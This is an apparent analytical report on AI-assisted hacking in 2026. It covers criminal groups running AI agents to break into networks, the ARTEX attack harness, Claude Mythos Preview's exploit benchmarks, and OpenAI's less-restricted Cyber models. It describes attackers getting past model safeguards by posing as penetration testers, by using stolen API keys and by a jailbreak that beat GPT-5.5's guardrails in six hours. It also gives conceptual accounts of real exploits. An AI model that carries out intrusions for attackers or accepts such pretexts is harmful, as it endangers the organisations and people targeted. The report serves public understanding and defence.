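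In the same report, Anthropic describes several criminals it suspects belong to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Members of the group also stole API keys, the codes that let a company's programs use a commercial model. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stolen keys make access controls less effective, because the attackers' requests appear to the AI company to come from a legitimate customer.

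Attackers can avoid Western companies' controls by choosing another model. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran DeepSeek, a general-purpose Chinese model, inside a harness called Hermes Agent and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. DeepSeek searched for vulnerable systems, found exploits and began attacks without further help. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to a combination of this automated searching and the hacker's manual exploitation. The human therefore did more of the decisive work than GTG-1002's operators reportedly did.

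### ARTEX and the rise in attacks in autumn 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own outer harness, but by late 2026 an attacker could download one. In August, a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, released ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that turns a goal written in ordinary language into commands for AI agents. Li denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available.

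ARTEX has no model of its own. According to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, it can work with any model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Investigators examined copies of ARTEX that attackers were running and found that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI's explanation was that these models were capable, fairly cheap, and showed no visible safeguards when a user presented the task as penetration testing. GTG-1002 had used the same pretext with Claude, but had also needed to hide the purpose of each job.

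Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the bureau's alert of 13 November, reports that attackers using ARTEX stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, they compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. According to the alert, ARTEX also lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once.

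This is hard to reconcile with the evidence from criminal forums, where Hughes and colleagues found beginners still complaining in the first half of 2026 that AI was no use to them. Timing may explain the difference, because their data end in July and ARTEX appeared in August. The forums may also attract different people from those behind the recorded attacks, some of whom were experienced. Greig reports that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the ConnectWise attack.

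Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was slower to see a change. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

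These statements may be compatible, since AI-assisted attacks could have risen sharply without changing the total much. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gives no figures for the increase. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks disrupted services and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

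The NCSC blamed "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses originally made for authorised testing. Attackers were combining them with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency named six of these frameworks, of which ARTEX was the most prominent. It said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with familiar tools, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The harnesses made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, but also easy to detect, so the agency may be missing attackers who use AI more discreetly.

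News reports have sometimes treated ARTEX as an AI in its own right. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, introduces it as "an AI system", though the article also quotes the FBI's more exact description, an "agentic platform" driven by a large language model. The difference matters for government policy because restricting ARTEX would leave the models available to other harnesses, and if one model were restricted, ARTEX users could switch to another. The article also says that no evidence connected ARTEX to a series of outages at American companies and agencies that coincided with the FBI's alert.

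The FBI then adopted a much less exact term. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned of "Super Intelligence (SI)-enabled" campaigns that had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. Superintelligence normally means AI that far exceeds human ability, but the notice describes software that probes login pages, tries common passwords on many accounts and quickly adjusts requests that fail. Some of this software identifies itself to the websites it attacks with labels such as "artex-auth-pentest".

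Three weeks earlier, the FBI had reported that most ARTEX users were running inexpensive Chinese models. The attacks, as the December notice describes them, would not have required more advanced models. The web page for *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) was titled "FBI warns hackers are using AI agents", which describes the attacks more accurately than the FBI's own headline.

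## Claude Mythos Preview, a general model described as a hacking model

The attackers who used Claude Code and ARTEX worked with models that anyone could buy or download. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not put on general sale because it feared what attackers could do with it. Anthropic said the model's hacking ability came with its skill at programming. But the company released it only through a security programme, Project Glasswing, and much of the coverage described the model as made for hacking.

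### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Mythos Preview as an unreleased general-purpose model that could outdo all but the best human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in their systems before models of similar ability became common. Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars' worth of free use. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

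Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the tests behind the announcement in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They write that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. They say its abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

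Only Anthropic can check its statement that it did not "explicitly" train Mythos Preview to hack. Even if that is true, the model could have learned a great deal about hacking from its general training, because any large collection of public text includes material on the subject. When researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit some old Linux flaws, it occasionally referred to published walkthroughs.

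The harness was not specialised either. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment without internet access, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview as its model, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with the most promising files, and a final copy judged whether the reported flaws were real and important. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than 20,000 dollars in total.

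### Why coding skill brings hacking skill

Many software flaws are places where code does something its programmer did not intend. To find one, a model has to work out what the code is meant to do, what it actually does, and which inputs make the two differ. Programmers do the same when they debug.

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but didn't check the start, which was normally harmless. Mythos Preview found that a single report could crash the machine if it both removed the only gap on the list and added a new one, because OpenBSD would then write to a place in memory that no longer existed.

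The computer stores these numbers in a fixed amount of space, so they wrap around like a car's mileage counter. If an attacker sends a start value for the stretch about two billion away from the real ones, it counts as both below one number and above a larger one, which had looked impossible. The machine then crashes.

Finding this flaw required understanding the list, the missing check and the computer's arithmetic. Someone who understands all three also knows how to repair the code, so a model that gets better at fixing software also gets better at finding ways to attack it.

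Building an exploit is also a kind of programming, usually under awkward constraints. Mythos Preview found a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that let an outsider overwrite part of a server's memory. The attack it designed needed more than 1,000 bytes of data, but only 200 would fit. The model split the data across six requests, using the first five to put data in place and the last to trigger the attack. No human helped after the initial prompt, and the exploit gave complete control of the server. The model needed autonomy as well as programming skill, because it had to test and correct its work for hours.

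Exploits often require many steps to succeed in sequence, so a moderate gain in reliability at each step can make the whole exploit succeed much more often. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of its attempts, while one that gets each right 95% of the time will complete about 60%. These figures are only an illustration, but they may help explain why Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws yet almost never managed to exploit them.

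Test scores also suggest that programming and hacking skills rise together. A forum post titled *Claude Mythos Preview* compares the model's published scores with those of Opus 4.6. The score rose from 53.4% to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult programming tasks, and from 66.6% to 83.1% on CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge and reasoning barely changed, although both models were already above 90%.

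*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), covers many more models. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for general programming tasks. Both trends fit Anthropic's explanation, though neither can show how a particular company trained its model.

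### Exploits for Firefox and other software

Anthropic compared how well Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in the web browser Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

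According to Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, the company sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each, or 250 in all. The model succeeded in 72% of them. To count as a full success, it had to copy a secret file to another location, which ordinary code on a web page cannot do. The target was Firefox's engine for running web-page code, without the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would still have to get past that sandbox to take over a real user's machine.

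Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview tended to identify them as the best candidates even when it started from a different group of crashes. When Anthropic removed both, the model still did better than its predecessors, but its rate of complete success fell below 5%. The 181 successes still show a real difference in skill, because Opus 4.6 could exploit only one flaw in the set and did so unreliably.

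Outside researchers Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley have since built a harder test, *ExploitBench* (2026), which uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. Models earn points for each stage they reach, from triggering a flaw to taking full control of the V8 process. Mythos Preview reached the top stage on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main version of the test. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 could gain some control inside V8 but usually failed to get past the barrier around its memory.

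*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the top level on 21 flaws, counting runs in which the harness prompted it to keep going. The only other model to reach that level did so on two flaws, using a proprietary harness. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators verified the results.

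Cheng and colleagues also report results from ExploitGym, a university-led test with 898 known flaws in widely used software. With two hours per flaw and some of the targets' defences switched off, Mythos Preview built 157 working exploits and Opus 4.6 built 15.

The model had clear limits. Carlini and colleagues could not get it to break into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from another machine, even after several thousand scans. It did turn an ordinary user's access to a Linux machine into full control by combining as many as four flaws. Anthropic also reports in the system card that outside testers had an early version try to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and that it found no new way out.

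### The AI Security Institute's tests and GPT-5.5

In April, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers.

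GPT-5.5, OpenAI's new general-purpose model, caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it scored 71.4% on the institute's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap within the margin of error. Digital Watch gives much lower scores for the next-best models, with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts at The Last Ones, close to Mythos Preview's three successes. According to The Decoder, the institute concluded that hacking ability was emerging as a by-product of general progress in AI and that Mythos Preview was not a one-off.

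In May, AISI published results for a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones was now three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between six and three could be luck. AISI highlighted the change between checkpoints because it meant a model could become noticeably better at hacking without a new name or a public launch.

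| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83% | Opus 4.6: 67% |
| AISI expert tasks | Break into a single prepared target | 68.6% | GPT-5.5: 71.4% |
| The Last Ones | Take over a simulated company network | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| Firefox test | Build an exploit, with the sandbox removed | 181 of 250 | Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred |
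| ExploitGym | Build exploits for 898 known flaws | 157 | Opus 4.6: 15 |
| ExploitBench | Take full control of the V8 process | 21 of 41 flaws | Best other model: 2 of 41 |

Mythos Preview had large leads in building exploits for complex software, but GPT-5.5 was about as good at breaking into prepared targets and weakly defended networks. These results support Anthropic's account of where the ability came from, since a rival's general-purpose model reached a similar level in several areas at almost the same time.

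GPT-5.5 was also the model behind a consumer chatbot. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, and Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, both pointed out that it was comparable to Mythos and generally available. They were right about the model, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that OpenAI had put strict guardrails on the public versions.

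The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that bypassed the guardrails on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

### Small and open models on the same flaws

Several security companies responded to the announcement by testing publicly available models on the flaws Anthropic had described. Their results appeared to conflict, mostly because they gave the models different amounts of help.

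In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight models for AISLE, the security company he founded. He extracted the short, faulty function from FreeBSD and gave it to each model with an explanation of its role. All eight recognised the flaw, including an open-weight model small and cheap enough to run on a very large scale. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of errors, while another declared the same code safe.

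At a reader's suggestion, Fort then gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code. Only GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe in all three runs. Three of the others reported a vulnerability every time. A model that reports vulnerabilities in safe code is of limited use for searching a large program, because people would have to check thousands of false reports. Fort accepts this and argues that it makes the surrounding system, which chooses what to examine and filters the results, more important than the model.

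Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder version of the test. Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. None of the models gave a fully correct answer for either flaw in eight attempts per model. They did better when given only the faulty function. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then identified the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time, but still had trouble with the OpenBSD one.

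A third company, Vidoc Security, got better results by changing the harness. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports tests of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source programming agent. The model first divided a file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each section. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three, although it had failed in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. GPT-5.4 never found that flaw. Neither model fully reproduced two other flaws that Anthropic had described, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL.

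These tests show that public models could do much of the analysis in Anthropic's examples, at least when someone directed them to the right place. All three companies chose files or functions that they already knew contained a flaw. Anthropic's copies of Mythos Preview also worked on one file at a time, but they had to search whole systems without knowing which files were faulty. None of the tests required a working exploit. Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible plans, but nobody ran them. Vidoc left out the exploit and suggested that any remaining gap between Mythos Preview and public models was probably in writing exploits.

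AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc also had a commercial interest in their conclusion that systems built around AI models matter a great deal, because all three sell such systems. That interest does not invalidate their tests, and AISLE published its full transcripts.

A general model can also be mediocre at particular security tasks. In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* ranked Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups, below a free open-weight model, at finding one kind of website flaw, which lets users open other people's records by changing an identifier. Semgrep warned that it had scored Mythos by a different method and that the product it tested was set up to look for many kinds of flaw at once.

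### How a security programme shaped the coverage

Early reports generally called Mythos Preview a model and focused on its hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on launch day that only a handpicked group of companies would get it. Nolan's Fortune article, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (2026), used equally neutral words, but the picture above it showed a masked, hooded hacker at a bank of screens.

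Other descriptions suggested a purpose-built product. Malwarebytes' *Mythos* (2026) called the model an "AI tool too powerful for public release" and a potential "cyberweapon". A university page (ODU 2026) described it as "honed to excel" at simulated attacks, but linked to the post in which Carlini and colleagues said they had not trained it for this. The Decoder called it a "cybersecurity model" in *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, but explained in an article about GPT-5.5 that such abilities were a by-product of general improvement.

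*How Claude's Mythos AI model may cause security issues for your money*, an analysis piece for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, contrasted Mythos with "ordinary chatbots designed for general conversation" and said it had been built with exceptional abilities in coding, reasoning and cybersecurity. This compares a model with a product, but the models inside ordinary chatbots also write code and reason about it. One of them, GPT-5.5, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview in several hacking tests. Readers could easily conclude that the chatbots they used were a separate and harmless kind of AI.

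The RTÉ article also said that Anthropic presented the technology mainly as a defensive security tool. That was true of Project Glasswing, but Anthropic had called the model itself general-purpose. The article was otherwise careful, saying that Mythos was not a "rogue 'evil AI'" and that many attacks still succeed because of weak passwords and missing updates. It later predicted that AI systems in general would become more useful for hacking as their coding improved, which is hard to reconcile with its earlier contrast.

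The way Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview made people likely to mistake it for a hacking model. Anthropic announced it together with the security programme, whose partners were to use it for security work, and there was no public version that reporters could try on everyday tasks. Anthropic also gave the model's hacking ability as its reason for restricting access. People often infer a product's purpose from who is allowed to use it, but in this case Anthropic had restricted a general model because of one of its abilities.

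Anthropic employees used the same model for everyday research and engineering. The system card describes it trying to make code run faster and writing a tutorial about computer chips, in which a user caught several factual errors. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

Unusually, however, Anthropic did not block the partners' requests, so that defenders could work freely. Instead, it monitored their use of the model for signs of misuse, from computer worms to ordinary searches for vulnerabilities. It planned to block the most dangerous requests in any model of similar ability that it made generally available, and did so two months later with Fable 5.

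The Glasswing programme became less closely tied to Mythos in October, when Anthropic moved members to a tier of its Cyber Verification Program that also covers Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two models on general sale.

### Overstated fears and commercial motives

Anthropic could not show the public most of its evidence. When it announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some of their documents instead. Nobody can learn a document's contents from its fingerprint, but once the flaws are fixed and the document is published, anyone can check that the two match. The researchers acknowledged that withholding the details made their claims difficult to verify.

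The Decoder reports that some critics accused Anthropic of spreading fear to attract attention until it had enough computing power to serve more customers. It also cites the Financial Times, whose sources said Anthropic was holding the model back because it was short of computing power. Anthropic could have been short of computing power and also worried about misuse.

The best-known complaint came from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data transfer program built into many products. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing, Stenberg expected a long list of flaws from a Mythos scan but got one confirmed vulnerability of low severity. He called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The essay argues in response that curl is small in scope and has had more scrutiny than almost any other program.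 Fort replied in the comments that AISLE's own system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan.

Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than in curl. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* reports that Mozilla used the model to make 271 additional security fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Mozilla had the model, the source code and a team ready to make repairs, and its browser is much larger and more complicated than curl. Results from these two programs do not establish how the model would perform on a typical one.

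The essay also considers the argument that restricting Mythos Preview achieved little because GPT-5.5, which was already in public use, was as good at hacking. It accepts that the two were similar at general hacking and that GPT-5.5 was cheaper and so better for most purposes, but cites *ExploitBench* and tests by the security company XBOW as evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding and exploiting flaws in source code. XBOW found that Mythos Preview had its largest advantage when both models had to work from a website's code without probing the live site. The benchmark results support this, although the advantage may not have lasted. Axios reports that Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability, and GPT-5.5 had narrowed the gap in less than a month.

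Other sceptics thought the alarm was about the wrong problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, reports a security veteran's view that the hard part is fixing flaws, rather than finding them. Anthropic's experience supports this. It hired professional security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them to software makers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 sampled reports, so the model's judgement was fairly good, but people still had to confirm the flaws, write to the makers and wait for repairs.

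Human expertise also improved some of the most impressive attacks. Mythos Preview found and combined browser flaws without help, and Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to turn the results into more serious exploits. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning.

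The shortage of people to check and repair flaws is less reassuring when it comes to attackers. A software maker has to deal with every serious report, including the false ones, and get its customers to install the repairs, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can test it by trying the exploit.

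## OpenAI's cyber models and what special training changes

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although the company says it did not explicitly train the model for that. OpenAI, by contrast, gave several of its general-purpose models extra security training between April and November 2026 and offered them to approved professionals under names containing the word "Cyber". These models fit the label "hacking AI" better than most of the systems that receive it. OpenAI has published many of their scores beside those of the general models they came from, and the scores suggest that the training changed which requests the models refused much more than it changed their abilities.

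### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI announced the first of the line, GPT-5.4-Cyber, on 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls it "cyber-permissive", the company's word for a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI said it had also trained the model for additional abilities and named one, binary reverse engineering. Software companies usually sell programs as compiled instructions for a processor and keep the source code private. Reverse engineering means working out from those instructions what a program does. Defenders use it to study malware and to check products whose source code they can't see, and attackers use it to look for flaws in the same products.

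OpenAI did not make clear whether ordinary GPT-5.4 could not do this work or only refused to. Willison (2026) took the cyber model to be OpenAI's response to Mythos and found the announcement "difficult to follow".

The name GPT-5.5-Cyber covers two versions, so a claim about its hacking ability may be true of only one of them. On 7 May, OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a preview trained mainly to refuse less. On 22 June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced a full version that the company described as both more permissive and more capable.

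GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) counts four cyber models for the year, excluding the May preview.

| Model | Date in 2026 | General model it came from | What OpenAI said the extra training was for | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April | GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals, and work on compiled programs | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
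| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | GPT-5.5 | Mainly fewer refusals | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 22 June | GPT-5.5 | Fewer refusals and more skill | Verified defenders |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 10 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fewer refusals and more skill at some tasks | Approved Daybreak Red users |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | GPT-6 Astra | More skill, fewer refusals, and staying within the authorised targets | Selected Daybreak Red customers |

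OpenAI is unusual in training separate models for cyber work. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards on its general models instead, and Google does the same for approved defenders with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Shao.

### Access tiers and identity checks

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could join after an automated identity check. Willison describes this as a photo of a government ID, processed by the company Persona. In April OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they were defenders, and only people in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber.

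OpenAI checks identity because it thinks the risk depends on the user as well as the model. It also preferred criteria that a system could apply automatically and in the same way to everyone, writing that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

An identity document doesn't show whether a user owns the computer they want to attack, so OpenAI adds other controls, including legal declarations by the user, limits on approved uses, and monitoring. These controls make approved users easier to trace and ban, which may deter people who would have misused an anonymous account.

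By May OpenAI had three levels of access. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 had the standard safeguards. Approved users had the same model with classifiers that blocked fewer requests, so they could analyse malware, sort reported flaws by importance and test repairs. The classifiers still blocked requests to steal passwords, deploy malware, hide inside a compromised system or attack other people's systems. The third level was GPT-5.5-Cyber.

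OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August with *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defensive work, and Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' headline, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), described the change well, because GPT-5.6-Cyber differed from the model it came from mainly in having lighter restrictions.

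Criminals already trade in login tokens for AI services, and a Daybreak user's token would be more useful to them than an ordinary one because it gives access to models with relaxed safeguards. From 1 June OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to log in with a method that resists phishing. From 1 September it required a hardware security key for every individual Daybreak account, so that a thief with only the password cannot sign in without the physical device. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that programs using that model must also, by default, send their requests from approved networks.

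OpenAI also wants to monitor how its most permissive models are used. In April it warned that it might limit use of the cyber models by business customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, or who reach them through another company's platform, because it has less information about who is using the models and why.

The models also cost more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists a price of $12.50 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), compared with $5 for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion worth of subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Many organisations will use the technology without an account, because a partner programme announced in June lets security companies build GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards into products they sell. Their customers get no direct access to the model.

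### What the completion rates measure

For the launch of GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI measured how often its models would respond to advanced requests. These included bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine, and combining several flaws into one attack, known as an exploit chain.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
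| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol raised its completion rate by only half a percentage point, so almost all the refusals must come from the model itself. OpenAI had been adding safety training specific to hacking since GPT-5.2, and an approved account does not undo that training. The company had to change the weights to get a model that would do this work.

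OpenAI describes the test as showing how often a model "will respond", so the rates measure willingness, not whether the responses worked. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed more than 60 times as many of these requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not show that it is 60 times better at hacking.

OpenAI wrote the test itself and filled it with the kind of work that its general models are supposed to decline. Daybreak Blue users mostly want other things, such as a review of their code or an explanation of a piece of malware, so Blue can still be useful to them despite the 2.0% result. OpenAI recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders.

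OpenAI had built GPT-5.5-Cyber to be permissive, but it still failed to complete more than four in ten of the requests. Security researchers had complained about this. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies can keep a person signed in to websites, so whoever copies them may be able to use that person's accounts. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its classifiers, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

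A penetration tester might need such a program to show a client what an intruder could take, and a thief would need it to steal. The request, as OpenAI published it, doesn't mention a client or permission. The text gave GPT-5.6-Cyber no way to distinguish a tester from a thief, so the protection against misuse came from vetting and monitoring the account.

### Mixed results on skill

In OpenAI's June figures, the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber outscored GPT-5.5 on three tests. It scored 85.6% against 81.8% on CyberGym, where a model reproduces known flaws. On SEC-bench Pro, where a model finds flaws in complex software and demonstrates them, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. The largest difference was on ExploitGym, where a model must produce working exploits, with scores of 39.5% and 25.95%.

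Refusals may explain some of that last difference, since a model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task. OpenAI does not state which safeguards GPT-5.5 had during the tests. Safeguards can have a large effect. In later results, GPT-6 Astra scored zero on ExploitGym with standard safeguards and 42.4% with relaxed ones, according to *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026), a Korean programmers' forum post that compares OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Cyber with its system card.

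The August results for GPT-5.6-Cyber were more mixed. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's zero-day test, in which a model receives the current version of an open-source program, looks for unknown flaws, writes the most damaging exploits it can, and reports how serious the flaws are. OpenAI attributes the better score to specialised training.

GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar test that gave more credit for good reports. The test required a model to find flaws in a program known to contain at least one, prove they were real, and write them up for the maintainers who would fix them. OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. That would be a weakness in a tool for defenders, because maintainers have to understand a flaw to fix it, but it does not suggest that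 the model had become worse at finding flaws.

GPT-5.6-Cyber was also behind on ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's V8 engine. ExploitBench is harder than ExploitGym because more of the software's defences are switched on and the model gets less information about the flaw. With a limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue did best and used fewer tokens per solved task. With 600 turns, the gap narrowed.

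The effect of the turn limit suggests that GPT-5.6-Cyber trailed partly because it was slower. OpenAI notes that it tends to reason at greater length than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is more likely to run out of turns before finishing. Slowness may not explain the whole gap, because OpenAI reports that the gap narrowed, not that it closed. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on some tasks it was directly trained to do. The ExploitBench result is consistent with training that helped with familiar kinds of work but did not carry over well to a harder kind.

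As evidence of GPT-5.6-Cyber's skill, OpenAI cites a real flaw the model found in V8, which turns the code on a web page into faster code. V8 leaves out safety checks that seem unnecessary, but in one case it wrongly skipped a check while converting a value to a whole number. A missing value could then become a very large number, and if the page used that number as a position in a list, it could read or change memory far outside the list. Google confirmed and fixed this flaw. The model also found a second flaw that let an attacker get past the barrier around V8's memory.

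This was difficult work, but OpenAI reports no attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same task, so the discovery is not evidence of what the special training contributed. OpenAI had described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens.

Scores from different months are also hard to compare. In August, OpenAI moved ExploitGym to a new, more secure test environment, where GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber. Yet GPT-5.6-Cyber's score of 32.1% in Park's figures from November is lower than the 39.5% GPT-5.5-Cyber scored in June, before the move.

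### GPT-6 Cyber and the share due to special training

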